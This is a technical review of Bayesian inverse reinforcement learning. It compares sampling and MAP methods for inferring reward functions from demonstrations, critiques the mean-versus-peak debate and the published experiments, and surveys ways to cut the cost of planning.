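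The sampler with proposals from the prior had a lower loss than the demonstrator in all settings, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The Gibbs sampler's loss was generally between the two, but it did not consistently beat the demonstrator. MWAL stayed close to the demonstrator and never beat it. The linear programme and the 2007 model did not improve on the demonstrator on average and were often much worse. Longer demonstrations helped the two new samplers more than the other methods, and the ranking did not change with the number of states. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis plot these results as curves and do not give the losses as numbers.

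An observer can outperform a softmax demonstrator because the demonstrator makes random mistakes, which the policy computed from the inferred rewards doesn't repeat. The test also favoured the new samplers, since the demonstrators followed exactly the behaviour model used in the samplers and the true rewards came from the same family of Beta distributions as the prior.

The gap between the two samplers probably means that at least one of them had not converged. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's model, the unobserved rewards have no influence on the agent's actions, so including them leaves the reward posterior unchanged, and the two samplers should give nearly the same answer once both have converged. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead presumed that estimating the reward sequence made the Gibbs sampler worse.

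### The starting point of the 2007 model

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used plain Metropolis-Hastings instead of PolicyWalk for the 2007 model. Their preliminary tests showed that it was sufficient and that restricting the rewards to a grid brought no improvement. The starting point mattered most. Other starting points, such as a draw from the prior, generally gave worse results than the linear programme's solution, where they started the chain at Ramachandran's suggestion. From there, sampling improved on the initial reward function consistently, but only slightly.

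They also report checking that 10,000 samples were enough for this chain to converge. However, a converged chain no longer depends on where it started. The acceptance rule they describe for this model again uses proposals from the prior, so the chain may have stayed near a good starting point because it rarely drew anything better.

Standard checks can miss this kind of failure. R-hat, a common check, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each, and a value near 1 counts as a sign of convergence. Brown proved that when the proposals are likely to miss an important region, all the chains can give similar results and pass the check even though their averages are wrong.

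Another weakness of the comparison is that the acceptance ratio Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give for the 2007 model leaves out the softmax denominator. This omission could also explain the model's poor results, which they attributed to a restrictive prior.

### Several demonstrators

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) models several people who perform a task with different preferences. Each demonstrator has a separate reward function and β, drawn from a shared population distribution that the observer also infers. A single reward function may fit none of the demonstrators, and analysing each person separately wastes information when their preferences are similar. With a shared distribution, if nine players of a game clearly value gold, the observer will expect the tenth to value it too, and will need less evidence to conclude this.

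They replaced the independent Beta priors with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum separates the scale of the rewards from β.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws complete hypotheses from the prior and weights each by its likelihood, a technique called importance sampling. In a test with a chain of five states, they found it very inefficient when the demonstrations were long. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that importance sampling too needs a number of samples exponential in the relative entropy. With several demonstrators, a hypothesis must explain all their records at once.

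In random MDPs with 20 demonstrators and 50 recorded steps from each, a Metropolis-Hastings version produced clearly better policies than the earlier sampler, which assumed one reward function for everyone. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also proposed a model without a softmax. The observer first infers a distribution over policies directly from the recorded actions, then considers reward functions under which those policies would be nearly optimal. A prior on policy loss, such as an exponential distribution, expresses how close to optimal the policies are expected to be. For example, a policy that takes the first branch of the fork 75% of the time has a loss below 1 for any x between about −0.15 and 0.44.

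For a finite set of reward functions with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that with K sampled policies the expected error in the estimated values is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the limit is 0.70, while the values can be as high as 20. The limit doesn't depend on the number of states, but the finite set must contain a good reward function, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each candidate. Constant rewards also become a problem again, because under this model they explain any behaviour perfectly.

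Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, returned to inferring policies first, for games in which players may care about one another's rewards. They compared this approach with a softmax likelihood averaged over an exponential prior on β. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the softmax likelihood estimated the players' altruism with an error of 0.040. Inferring policies first gave an error of 0.024 when they scored each policy by its distance from a softmax response, but 0.392 when they scored it by the value lost, as in 2011.

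All these models assume that the observer either knows who produced each demonstration or treats each one as a separate task. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* instead infers how many kinds of demonstrator there are and which trajectories belong together. With β fixed at 5, its sampler found three groups among 20 trajectories from two simulated experts after 300 rounds, but sorted them perfectly after 500. With three experts whose behaviour overlapped, it found the right number of groups but assigned many trajectories to the wrong group.

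### Unknown environments

So far the observer has known the transition probabilities. A Bayesian can put a prior on them too, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the difficulty is in planning, because the best policy is harder to find when the environment is uncertain.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, avoid estimating the transition probabilities. Along a recorded trajectory, the value of each action should equal its reward plus γ times the value of the next recorded action. They express rewards and values as weighted sums of features and solve these equations by least squares. This yields a fixed matrix that converts any reward weights into Q-values, so the program needs no planning step. These Q-values are for following the demonstrator's own policy, so they are close to Q* only if the demonstrator is nearly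 optimal. For actions the demonstrator never takes, the values come only from extrapolation from the features.

An even simpler version infers the weights of the Q-function directly. In both versions, Tossou and Dimitrakakis look for the most probable set of weights instead of sampling. With flat priors this is a concave problem that a standard optimiser solves quickly, and β can take any positive value because rescaling the weights compensates for it. However, this approach gives the observer no measure of uncertainty.

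Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested the method on blackjack, a 32 × 32 gridworld and tic-tac-toe, with 10 to 10,000 demonstrations. In blackjack, the version with reward weights did better than all the competing methods, even though those were given a model of the environment. In tic-tac-toe, the learned policies beat a random opponent more often than the demonstrator did, and never lost to an optimal opponent. The 2011 sampler, one of the competing methods, stopped improving in the gridworld as the data grew. A falling acceptance rate would produce this result, but they do not report one. For blackjack, they describe the 2011 sampler inconsistently, as both failing completely and improving with more data.

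The demonstrator may not know the environment either. A driver who takes a slow road may like the scenery or wrongly believe the road is fast. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward function and the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment together. Their prior favours beliefs that agree with the recorded transitions, and a parameter sets how strongly. This reduces the ambiguity between a high reward and an over-optimistic belief but does not remove it. If the observer assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are very accurate, the method amounts to planning for the worst case wherever the demonstrations provide no data. In simulated robot tasks, it outperformed earlier methods that also learned from recorded data alone. Like Tossou and Dimitrakakis, Wei and colleagues computed only the most probable answer.

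## Mean or peak: the 2007 theorem and the 2011 reply

Wei and colleagues, like Tossou and Dimitrakakis, looked for the most probable reward function, the peak of the posterior, which is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. The 2007 method uses the posterior mean instead. An observer who needs a single reward function has to choose between them, and the two can lead to different actions. Ramachandran and Amir gave a theorem in favour of the mean. Choi and Kim replied in 2011 with an example in which the mean reward contradicts the demonstrations but the MAP reward does not.

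### The case for the mean

Ramachandran and Amir begin with the cost of a wrong answer. In reward learning, a common measure of this cost is the squared distance between the reported reward function R̂ and the true one. Write R̄ for the posterior mean and E for an average over the posterior. Then

E‖R − R̂‖² = E‖R − R̄‖² + ‖R̄ − R̂‖².

The first term on the right is the spread of the posterior, which does not depend on the observer's report. The second term is zero when the observer reports the mean. If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors instead, the best report is the median of each state's reward. For the fork with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] and one observed choice, the mean is 0.48, the median is 0.50 and the peak is at 1.

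In apprenticeship learning, the observer wants the policy with the lowest expected policy loss over the posterior. A direct search would have to compare every policy under every plausible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimizes this expected loss, so the observer can plan just once.

The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. As the background section showed, V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. Let w(s, π) be the row of this matrix for state s. Its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state when an agent starts in s and follows π. The average value of the policy over the posterior is then

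E[V^π(s, R)] = E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · R̄,

which is the value of π under the mean reward. The optimal policy for R̄ maximises this quantity in every state at once. The loss in state s is V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), which is never negative, so the expected loss summed over all states is

Σ E[V*(s, R)] − Σ w(s, π) · R̄.

The first sum does not depend on π, so minimising the loss means maximising the second sum. The optimal policy for the mean reward does that.

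The argument works for any known transition probabilities, so an observer who has computed R̄ in one environment can use it to plan in another with the same states, and the resulting policy will again have the lowest expected loss. R̄ also works for every start state, because the proof holds for each state separately.

### Where the theorem fails

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every norm of the loss vector, but their proof holds only for the sum. A counterexample needs only two forks and two equally likely reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The table shows the value an agent loses by each choice.

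| Choice | Loss under R₁ | Loss under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First fork, left | 1 | 0 |
| First fork, right | 0 | 1.2 |
| Second fork, left | 0 | 1 |
| Second fork, right | 1.2 | 0 |

Going left has an expected loss of 0.5 at each fork, compared with 0.6 for going right, so the optimal policy for the mean reward goes left at both. Its losses at the two forks are (1, 0) under R₁ and (0, 1) under R₂. Each vector has Euclidean length 1, so the expected Euclidean loss is 1.

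If the agent instead goes right at the first fork, the losses become (0, 0) under R₁ and (1.2, 1) under R₂. The second vector has length √(1.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.56, so the expected Euclidean loss falls to 0.78. The expected sum of losses rises from 1 to 1.1, as it must if the theorem holds for sums. The expected largest single loss also falls, from 1 to 0.6.

The published proof does not account for which losses occur together, although the expectation of a norm depends on this. Two losses of 1 sum to 2, but the Euclidean length of the vector (1, 1) is only 1.41, so a policy lowers its expected norm by having its losses under the same reward function. Few observers would want that, because the switched policy risks a total loss of 2.2, while the original never loses more than 1. Observers who worry about bad outcomes can give them extra weight. Brown, Niekum and Petrik do this in *Supplementary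 Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* with an objective that balances expected performance against performance in the worst cases.

The error does not affect the 2007 experiments, which measured policy loss as a sum over states.

### Choi and Kim's chain

Choi and Kim objected that the mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row, s1 to s5, and γ = 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always returns it to s1. The true reward is 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between, so the best policy is to choose the first action in every state.

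The observer sees optimal actions for all five states and knows the rewards of the three middle states. The unknown rewards of s1 and s5 lie between 0 and 1, and their priors are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred on the true values. Choi and Kim found that the posterior mean lies outside the optimality region. The optimal policy for the mean reward returns to s1 from s1, while the MAP reward gives the true optimal policy. With a uniform prior, the policy for the mean reward also returns to s1 from s2, and the MAP reward still gives the true optimal policy.

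Suppose an agent that tries to step off the end of the chain stays where it is. An agent that makes the mistake of always returning to s1 then collects 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 from that state, less than half the optimal policy's 2.14.

Under the same assumption, heading right everywhere is optimal only if the reward of s1 is at most 0.26 times the reward of s5, which is true in 13% of the square of possible rewards. An observer with a uniform prior is therefore initially 87% confident that the demonstrator should stay in s1. The demonstrations have to overcome this belief, but at β = 1 they provide little evidence about which action is better in s1. Even under the true reward function, the softmax gives the demonstrator's action there a probability of only 0.53, because taking the other action once is only 0.11 worse.

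The problem in the chain is that the inconsistent reward functions keep too much probability, not that there are infinitely many of them. At the fork, infinitely many negative values of x also remain possible after one observed choice, but together they have a probability of 7.7% and do not change the sign of the mean. As a rough illustration, if the posterior were flat inside the optimality region and flat at a lower level outside it, the mean would leave the region whenever the region's probability fell below 84%.

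If the posterior gave no probability to reward functions outside the region, the mean would lie inside it. Linear inequalities define the region, so it is convex, and the average of points in a convex set lies in the set. The mean leaves the region only because the softmax allows for mistakes by the demonstrator.

The version with Gaussian priors also favours the peak from the start. Choi and Kim write that they set the prior mean to the true reward, but restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 cuts off much of each Gaussian. The prior's peak stays at the true values of 0.1 and 1, while its mean moves to about 0.47 and 0.54, far outside the optimality region. The version with a uniform prior does not have this flaw, and its MAP reward is 0 for s1 and 1 for s5, which gives the right policy but misses the small reward in s1.

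### Why both can be right

The chain example does not contradict the 2007 theorem, because the two involve different standards for a good estimate. The theorem concerns the average loss over the reward functions that the observer considers possible. Choi and Kim check whether the resulting policy agrees with the demonstrations, which in their example come from a demonstrator known to be optimal. An observer who accepts the posterior in the chain expects returning to s1 to yield more reward on average. The observer is wrong about this demonstrator, but no policy has a lower expected loss under that posterior than returning to s1.

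If the observer knows that the demonstrator is optimal, the likelihood should use a large β. The posterior then has little probability outside the optimality region, and the posterior mean moves inside that region. If the demonstrator can make mistakes, matching every recorded action is a poor goal. The policies inferred by the samplers in the previous section outperformed the demonstrators because they did not repeat the demonstrators' mistakes.

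The MAP reward does not guarantee agreement either. Under a narrow Laplacian prior (b = 0.1), the posterior peak for the fork stays at x = 0 after one observed choice, and a planner using that value is indifferent between the branches. An observer who mainly wants to predict the demonstrator's next action should average each action's softmax probability over the posterior and choose the action with the highest average. This calculation needs the whole posterior, and neither the mean reward nor the MAP reward always gives the same answer.

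### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim also argued that the peak connects Bayesian inference to methods that were not designed as Bayesian. They replaced the softmax likelihood by a more general form, exp(βf(D, R)), where the score f measures how well a reward function R fits the demonstrations D. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

βf(D, R) + ln P(R).

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of this kind, with one term for fit and another that favours some reward functions over others. Choi and Kim listed five of them and gave the score and prior that reproduce each.

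| Algorithm | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for trajectories | The demonstrator's estimated value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, simplified | The same difference, plain or squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL | The learned policy's smallest advantage over the demonstrator in any feature total | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
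| Maximum entropy | The log-probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced maximum margin planning in 2006. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms all others by a margin. Choi and Kim leave out the method's loss function. The method's penalty on long reward vectors corresponds to a Gaussian prior, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is −‖R‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Policy matching, by Neu and Szepesvári (2007), adjusts the rewards until a smoothed optimal policy reproduces the observed action frequencies.

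Choi and Kim give proofs in the appendix to *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Each proof is a few lines long because the algorithm and the MAP estimate maximise the same expression. The proof for maximum margin planning omits a minus sign before the squared score. The score is the demonstrator's value minus the optimal value, so maximising its square would make the gap as large as possible.

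The recasting shows what the algorithms have in common, but it does not turn all of them into inference from a model of behaviour. For every reward function, a likelihood must give probabilities that add up to 1 over all possible demonstrations. The maximum-entropy score is the logarithm of such a probability. For the other scores, exp(βf) would need a normaliser that may change with R, and including it could move the peak. If the score measures the gap between the demonstrator's value and the optimal value, a reward of zero everywhere makes that gap zero, so a uniform prior does not rule out this trivial answer.

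### The Laplacian-prior theorem

Ramachandran and Amir had already made one such connection in 2007. They stated that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplacian prior. They omitted the proof for lack of space.

The theorem and the uniform prior in Choi and Kim's table concern different algorithms, so the apparent conflict between them is not real. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives two algorithms for a fully known policy and one for recorded trajectories. For a known policy in a finite world, the linear programme maximises the margin between the best and second-best actions, summed over states, minus a penalty λ‖R‖₁ on the absolute size of the rewards. The log density of a Laplacian prior is −‖R‖₁/b plus a constant, so the prior supplies exactly this penalty.

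The equivalence holds for the penalty but not for how the two methods score the demonstrations. In the fork example, the margin is 9x. With x limited to [−1, 1], the linear programme maximises 9x − λ|x|, which gives x = 1 if λ is below 9 and x = 0 if λ is above 9. With the softmax likelihood and a Laplacian prior of b = 0.5, the posterior instead peaks at x ≈ 0.14, between those two values.

Leaving out the softmax denominator, as the 2007 formulas do, does not repair the theorem in general, because the linear programme compares the chosen branch with the rejected one and the formula without the denominator does not. The theorem does hold exactly if the score f in Choi and Kim's general form is the margin itself.

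*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) makes the stricter assumption that every observed action is optimal, so each action imposes linear constraints that cut off part of a Gaussian prior. Finding the peak of what remains is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. But if the prior has mean zero and the constraints allow ties, the peak is the all-zero reward, which satisfies every constraint and has the highest prior density. Avoiding this trivial answer requires a positive margin in the constraints or a prior with a different mean.

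### Climbing to the peak

Choi and Kim found the MAP reward under the softmax likelihood by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. This requires the slope of Q*, which changes at the borders between optimality regions (see the background section).

Choi and Kim proved that, despite these changes, V* and Q* are differentiable everywhere except on the borders, which have zero volume. The optimal value of a state is the largest value that any policy achieves, V*(s, R) = max w(s, π) · R over all policies π. A maximum of linear functions is convex, with kinks where the optimal policy changes. At the fork, for example, the optimal value is 9x for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the slope is undefined only at x = 0. Inside a region, the slope of V* is the matrix (I − γT^π)⁻¹. On a border, the program can use the slope from either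 side.

Each step needs an optimal policy for the current rewards and the inverse of a matrix, so Choi and Kim stored their results for later use:

1. For the starting reward function, find an optimal policy and compute the inequalities that define its optimality region. Store both.
2. Take a step in the direction of the gradient.
3. Check whether the new reward function satisfies the inequalities of the current region. If it does, keep the current policy and reuse its matrix.
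4. If not, check the other stored regions, and reuse the policy of any that contains the new reward function.
5. If no stored region contains it, solve the new planning problem and add the result to the store.

PolicyWalk performs the same check as step 3 but stores only its latest policy. Storing every policy made the gradient method 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. Even without this, the gradient method was much faster than sampling because it needed far fewer iterations, and its advantage grew with the number of unknown rewards.

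Depending on the posterior's shape, the method may find a local peak rather than the highest one. The log-likelihood of one action is βQ* for that action minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Both terms are convex in the rewards, and the difference between two convex functions can have several peaks. Choi and Kim therefore expected the method to find a local peak in general. They argued that such a peak usually lies inside the optimality region of a policy consistent with the demonstrations, and that this makes it better than the mean in practice.

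### The gridworld results

Choi and Kim tested this claim in gridworlds of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares. They divided each grid into square blocks and gave every block its own reward weight. Each move had a 0.3 probability of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The discount factor γ was 0.99. Each set of demonstrations contained ten 50-step trajectories from an optimal policy, and they averaged the results over ten sets. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian and tried both that Gaussian and a uniform distribution as the prior.

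The table compares the posterior mean, estimated with a Markov chain, to the MAP reward under the same prior and softmax likelihood. Weight error is the Euclidean distance between the learned and true weights. Value loss is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, under the true weights.

| Prior | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
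|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim write that the MAP reward was consistently better on both measures. This holds for the Gaussian prior, although most of the differences are small. With the uniform prior, however, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four cases, and with 64 weights it also lost less value. For 576 and 1,024 weights, they report results for the gradient method but not for the sampler.

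The small weight errors under the Gaussian prior probably reflect the prior more than learning. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1, but their results fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better. If they used that value, guessing zero for all 576 weights would give an error of about 0.1 × √576 = 2.4, and the MAP error in that case was 2.40. With 36 weights, guessing zero would give an error of 0.6, lower than that of either estimate. Weight error is also a poor guide to behaviour. With 36 weights, maximum margin planning had a weight error of only 0.85 but a value loss of 10.74, while the next-highest loss was 2.49.

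The value losses are more informative. The 2007 theorem implies that no method can have a lower average value loss than the posterior mean if the true weights come from the prior, the demonstrators follow the assumed likelihood and the sampler has converged. The lower losses of the MAP reward under the Gaussian prior must therefore come from a violated assumption or from chance. The likelihood assumption was certainly violated, because the demonstrators were optimal and the softmax gives suboptimal actions positive probability. The sampler may also not have converged, since the posterior mean's value loss was four times as large with 36 weights as with 144, although the smaller problem should be easier to sample.

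The experiment is good evidence that the gradient method was the better practical choice in these gridworlds, at the settings and computing times Choi and Kim used. It is weaker evidence that the peak of a posterior is a better summary than its mean. Later work has nevertheless repeated this second, stronger conclusion. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* restates the argument about inconsistent reward functions, and *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) cites the 2011 paper for the claim that MAP inference is more accurate.

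### A car race and taxi routes

In a second experiment, Choi and Kim simulated a car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights, using a Gaussian prior. One demonstrator preferred low speeds, and both estimates recovered its policy. The other preferred high speeds, with a reward weight of 1 for the goal and 0.1 for high speed.

Both estimates greatly overstated how much the second driver valued speed. The mean gave high speed a weight of 0.32 and the goal 0.96, while the MAP reward gave them 0.29 and 1.00. These small differences had a large effect on behaviour, because a high enough reward for speed makes it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal. The demonstrator reached it in about 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25 and the mean's policy in 33. Choi and Kim found the difference between the two policies statistically significant.

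In the 2015 paper, Choi and Kim stopped measuring success by the distance between reward functions, because it can be misleading about the resulting policies. They compared value losses in new gridworlds instead, and the MAP reward again beat the mean. Their Markov chain ran for 20,000 iterations. A walk like PolicyWalk, with 20 grid spacings across the range of each reward, would need about 58,000 steps for each of 144 weights to cross its range once, so the chain may again have been too short. They also set β to 1 although the demonstrators in this test were optimal. This leaves more of the posterior outside the optimality region, which puts the mean at a disadvantage.

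Choi and Kim preferred the peak in their 2011 reply, but two years later, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they estimated rewards with the posterior mean because it minimises squared error. Their method infers which combinations of road properties matter to a driver, as well as their weights. They displayed the list of combinations from the most probable sample, because different samples can contain different numbers of combinations and an average list would have no clear meaning.

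They tested both estimates on 500 taxi trips in San Francisco. The mean predicted 48.70% of the route distance correctly and the most probable sample 48.42%, with standard errors of 0.70 and 0.54 percentage points. For individual turns, the figures were 86.28% and 86.22%. This comparison is fairer than the gridworld tests because both estimates came from the same Markov chain, and it shows no meaningful difference. Any sampler can supply both estimates, and Brown and Niekum present them as two ways to summarise one chain.

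### Objections to the peak

The location of the peak depends on how the observer chooses to express the reward. A probability density measures probability per unit of some quantity, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there and can move the peak. For example, with the Laplacian prior of b = 0.5 and one observed choice at the fork, the peak is at x ≈ 0.14. The observer could describe the same beliefs in terms of p, the probability that the demonstrator takes the first branch, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−9x)). Changing from x to p divides the density by 9p(1 − p), and for positive x the result is proportional to

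exp(−2x) × (1 + exp(9x)).

This function grows without limit as x increases. The peak is now at p = 1, which corresponds to an infinite reward, although the observer's beliefs have not changed. Multiplying all rewards by a constant would not have this effect, but most other changes of scale can move the peak.

The mean also depends on the scale, because the average value of p is not the value of p at the average reward. But the 2007 theorem is a reason to average on the reward scale, since values are linear in rewards. There is no comparable reason to choose a particular scale for the peak.

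Under a uniform prior, the peak also tends to lie on the boundary of the allowed rewards. If some reward function makes every recorded action strictly better than its alternatives, scaling it up keeps raising the likelihood until at least one reward reaches its limit. The peak can lie strictly inside the limits only if the record contains mistakes or ties. The posterior is flat along any weight that the demonstrations give no information about, so the gradient method leaves that weight at its starting value.

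This harms reward learning more than apprenticeship learning, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change the optimal policy. The gridworld results fit this explanation. Under the uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the true weights than the mean was in every case, yet their policies usually lost less value than the mean's. The problem is serious for an observer who wants the rewards themselves. Ramachandran (2011), in *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning*, says that this concern for the accuracy of the reward function distinguishes the Bayesian approach from other methods.

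Searching for the joint peak of the rewards and β can have the same result. In an example from the previous section, many visits to the fork establish that βx ≈ 0.154. The prior density is exp(−β) for β and uniform between 0 and 1 for x. Every pair with the right product fits the demonstrations equally well, and the prior favors small β, so the joint peak is at β = 0.154 and x = 1. The posterior mean of x is 0.44.

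Ramachandran and Amir's own objection was that the posterior typically has several peaks, and any one of them represents it less well than a central measure such as the mean. The junction example has two equally high peaks, one where only the first branch is valuable and one where only the second is. Gradient ascent returns whichever peak it climbs, so the resulting reward makes one branch worthless. The mean gives both branches the same reward, so a planner is correctly indifferent between them.

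However, the mean does not show that one branch is probably much better than the other. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that, with limited demonstrations, no single estimate captures the uncertainty about the reward. An observer at the junction who could test a branch before committing to it would have good reason to do so, but neither the mean nor the peak shows this.

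## 2009 to 2023: avoiding a full planning problem at every sample

Estimating the whole posterior, and not only its mean or peak, takes many samples, and each may require a planning run. Between 2009 and 2023, researchers found several ways to plan less often. Some of these methods still sample the exact posterior, while others approximate it.

### What a chain costs

Computing the values of a fixed policy takes about N³ operations, and policy iteration does this in every round. The table assumes five rounds per planning run, a chain of 10,000 samples and a computer that performs 10¹⁰ operations per second.

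| States | One policy evaluation | One planning run | Whole chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 58 days |

Planning takes less computation when each action has only a few possible outcomes. Value iteration, another standard planning method, starts from a guess at the optimal values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, taking the best action each time. In a grid of 1,000 squares with four actions and five possible next squares, one sweep through the states takes about 20,000 multiplications. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so reducing it to a thousandth takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99, which is still only about 14 million multiplications.

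Planning takes much longer when the program has no table of transition probabilities and has to train a policy by trial and error. If each training run took ten minutes, 10,000 samples would take 69 days. A chain may need to repeat the planning thousands of times, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a key challenge for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

The number of samples needed also grows with the number of unknown rewards, d. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction, and each proposal shifts every reward by a random amount, typically half that standard deviation. The program then accepts 64% of its proposals with 4 unknown rewards, but only 1.4% with 100. To keep the acceptance rate steady as d grows, the program must shrink its steps in proportion to 1/√d. The number of steps a random walk needs to cover the same distance then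 grows about in proportion to d.

PolicyWalk avoids most of these rejections by changing one reward at a time, but it needs N steps to change every reward once. Its stored policy saves some of the planning. If a sampler instead plans from scratch at every step, with one reward per state and N³ operations per policy evaluation, the total computation grows as N⁴, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16.

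### Reusing old value functions

Economists faced the same computational burden in models of dynamic discrete choice, which explain a series of decisions by people or firms who plan ahead, such as a firm's decisions about whether to enter or leave a market. The unknowns are a few parameters, such as the cost of entry and the profit per unit of capital, instead of a reward for every state. A program has to solve the firm's planning problem to calculate the likelihood of each set of parameter values.

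Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, combined the planning and the sampling in a single loop. Their program stores the value functions from earlier iterations and repeats four steps:

1. Propose new parameters θ′ near the current ones.
2. Estimate the future values under θ′ by averaging stored value functions, with more weight on those whose parameters were close to θ′.
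3. Calculate the likelihood from this estimate, and accept or reject θ′ by the usual Metropolis-Hastings rule.
4. Apply the Bellman equation once at θ′, and store the result.

With V_i for the value function stored for parameters θ_i, the estimate in step 2 is

V̂(s, θ) = Σ V_i(s) K((θ − θ_i)/h) / Σ K((θ − θ_i)/h), summing over the stored iterations i.

K is a kernel, a function that falls towards zero as distance grows. The bandwidth h sets how close two parameter vectors must be for one to affect the estimate for the other.

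In the two-state example, where B gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value of B is 10. Suppose the stored value functions from nearby proposals average 8 at B. Applying the Bellman equation once gives 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. As the walk returns to the same neighbourhood, newer values replace older ones in the average, and the estimate approaches 10. The program spreads the planning over many samples instead of completing it for each one.

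Imai and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from 100 firms over 100 periods, with a different profit rate for each firm and a discount factor of 0.98. They ran 10,000 iterations, discarded the first half, and repeated the experiment 50 times. On average, the posterior means were within one posterior standard deviation of the true parameters. The program took about 4 hours, compared with 31 hours for a Markov chain that solved every planning problem in full. A conventional maximum-likelihood program took 21 hours and estimated the average profit rate as 0.170 (the true value was 0.2).

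The advantage depends on how hard the planning problem is. When all firms had the same profit rate, so that the program no longer had to plan for each firm separately, full maximum likelihood did better than the new method. In follow-up work that Imai and colleagues describe, raising the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.8 doubled the running time of conventional methods, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.98 multiplied that time by 20, while the new method's running time did not increase. The rate at which value iteration's error shrinks predicts similar factors of 2.3 and 25 for conventional methods.

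Each step of the sampler depends on value functions from much earlier steps, so the sampler is not a Markov chain and the standard convergence proofs do not apply. Imai and colleagues proved that its draws still converge to the true posterior. The proof assumes that the program averages over ever more stored value functions, eventually drops the oldest ones and slowly reduces the bandwidth, and that proposals can reach every part of a bounded parameter space. In the experiments, the program used a fixed bandwidth and at most a few thousand stored value functions, so its answers were approximate.

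The method suits models with few parameters. For J parameters and bandwidth h, the proof requires the number of stored value functions to grow faster than h^(−9J). Halving the bandwidth therefore requires about 500 times as many value functions with one parameter, and 10²⁷ times as many with ten. This condition is sufficient for convergence and may be far stricter than necessary, but the method would still work poorly with many parameters. With 100 unknown rewards and the step size and bandwidth from the published experiments, a value function from ten accepted moves ago would typically have a relative weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, leaving the program almost nothing to average.

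Imai and colleagues recommend changing at most four or five parameters at once in larger models. They also warn that averaging over a long history can take more computation than solving the planning problem directly.

### Concentrating on states near the demonstrations

In a large environment, the demonstrator visits only a small part of the state space. How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, argued that the 2007 algorithm wastes effort by trying to infer rewards everywhere, because the demonstrations don't contain enough information for that. Their sampler uses a kernel to score each state by its similarity to the visited ones, and concentrates on the states with high scores. Widening the kernel extends high scores beyond the close neighbours of the demonstrated path to more of the environment.

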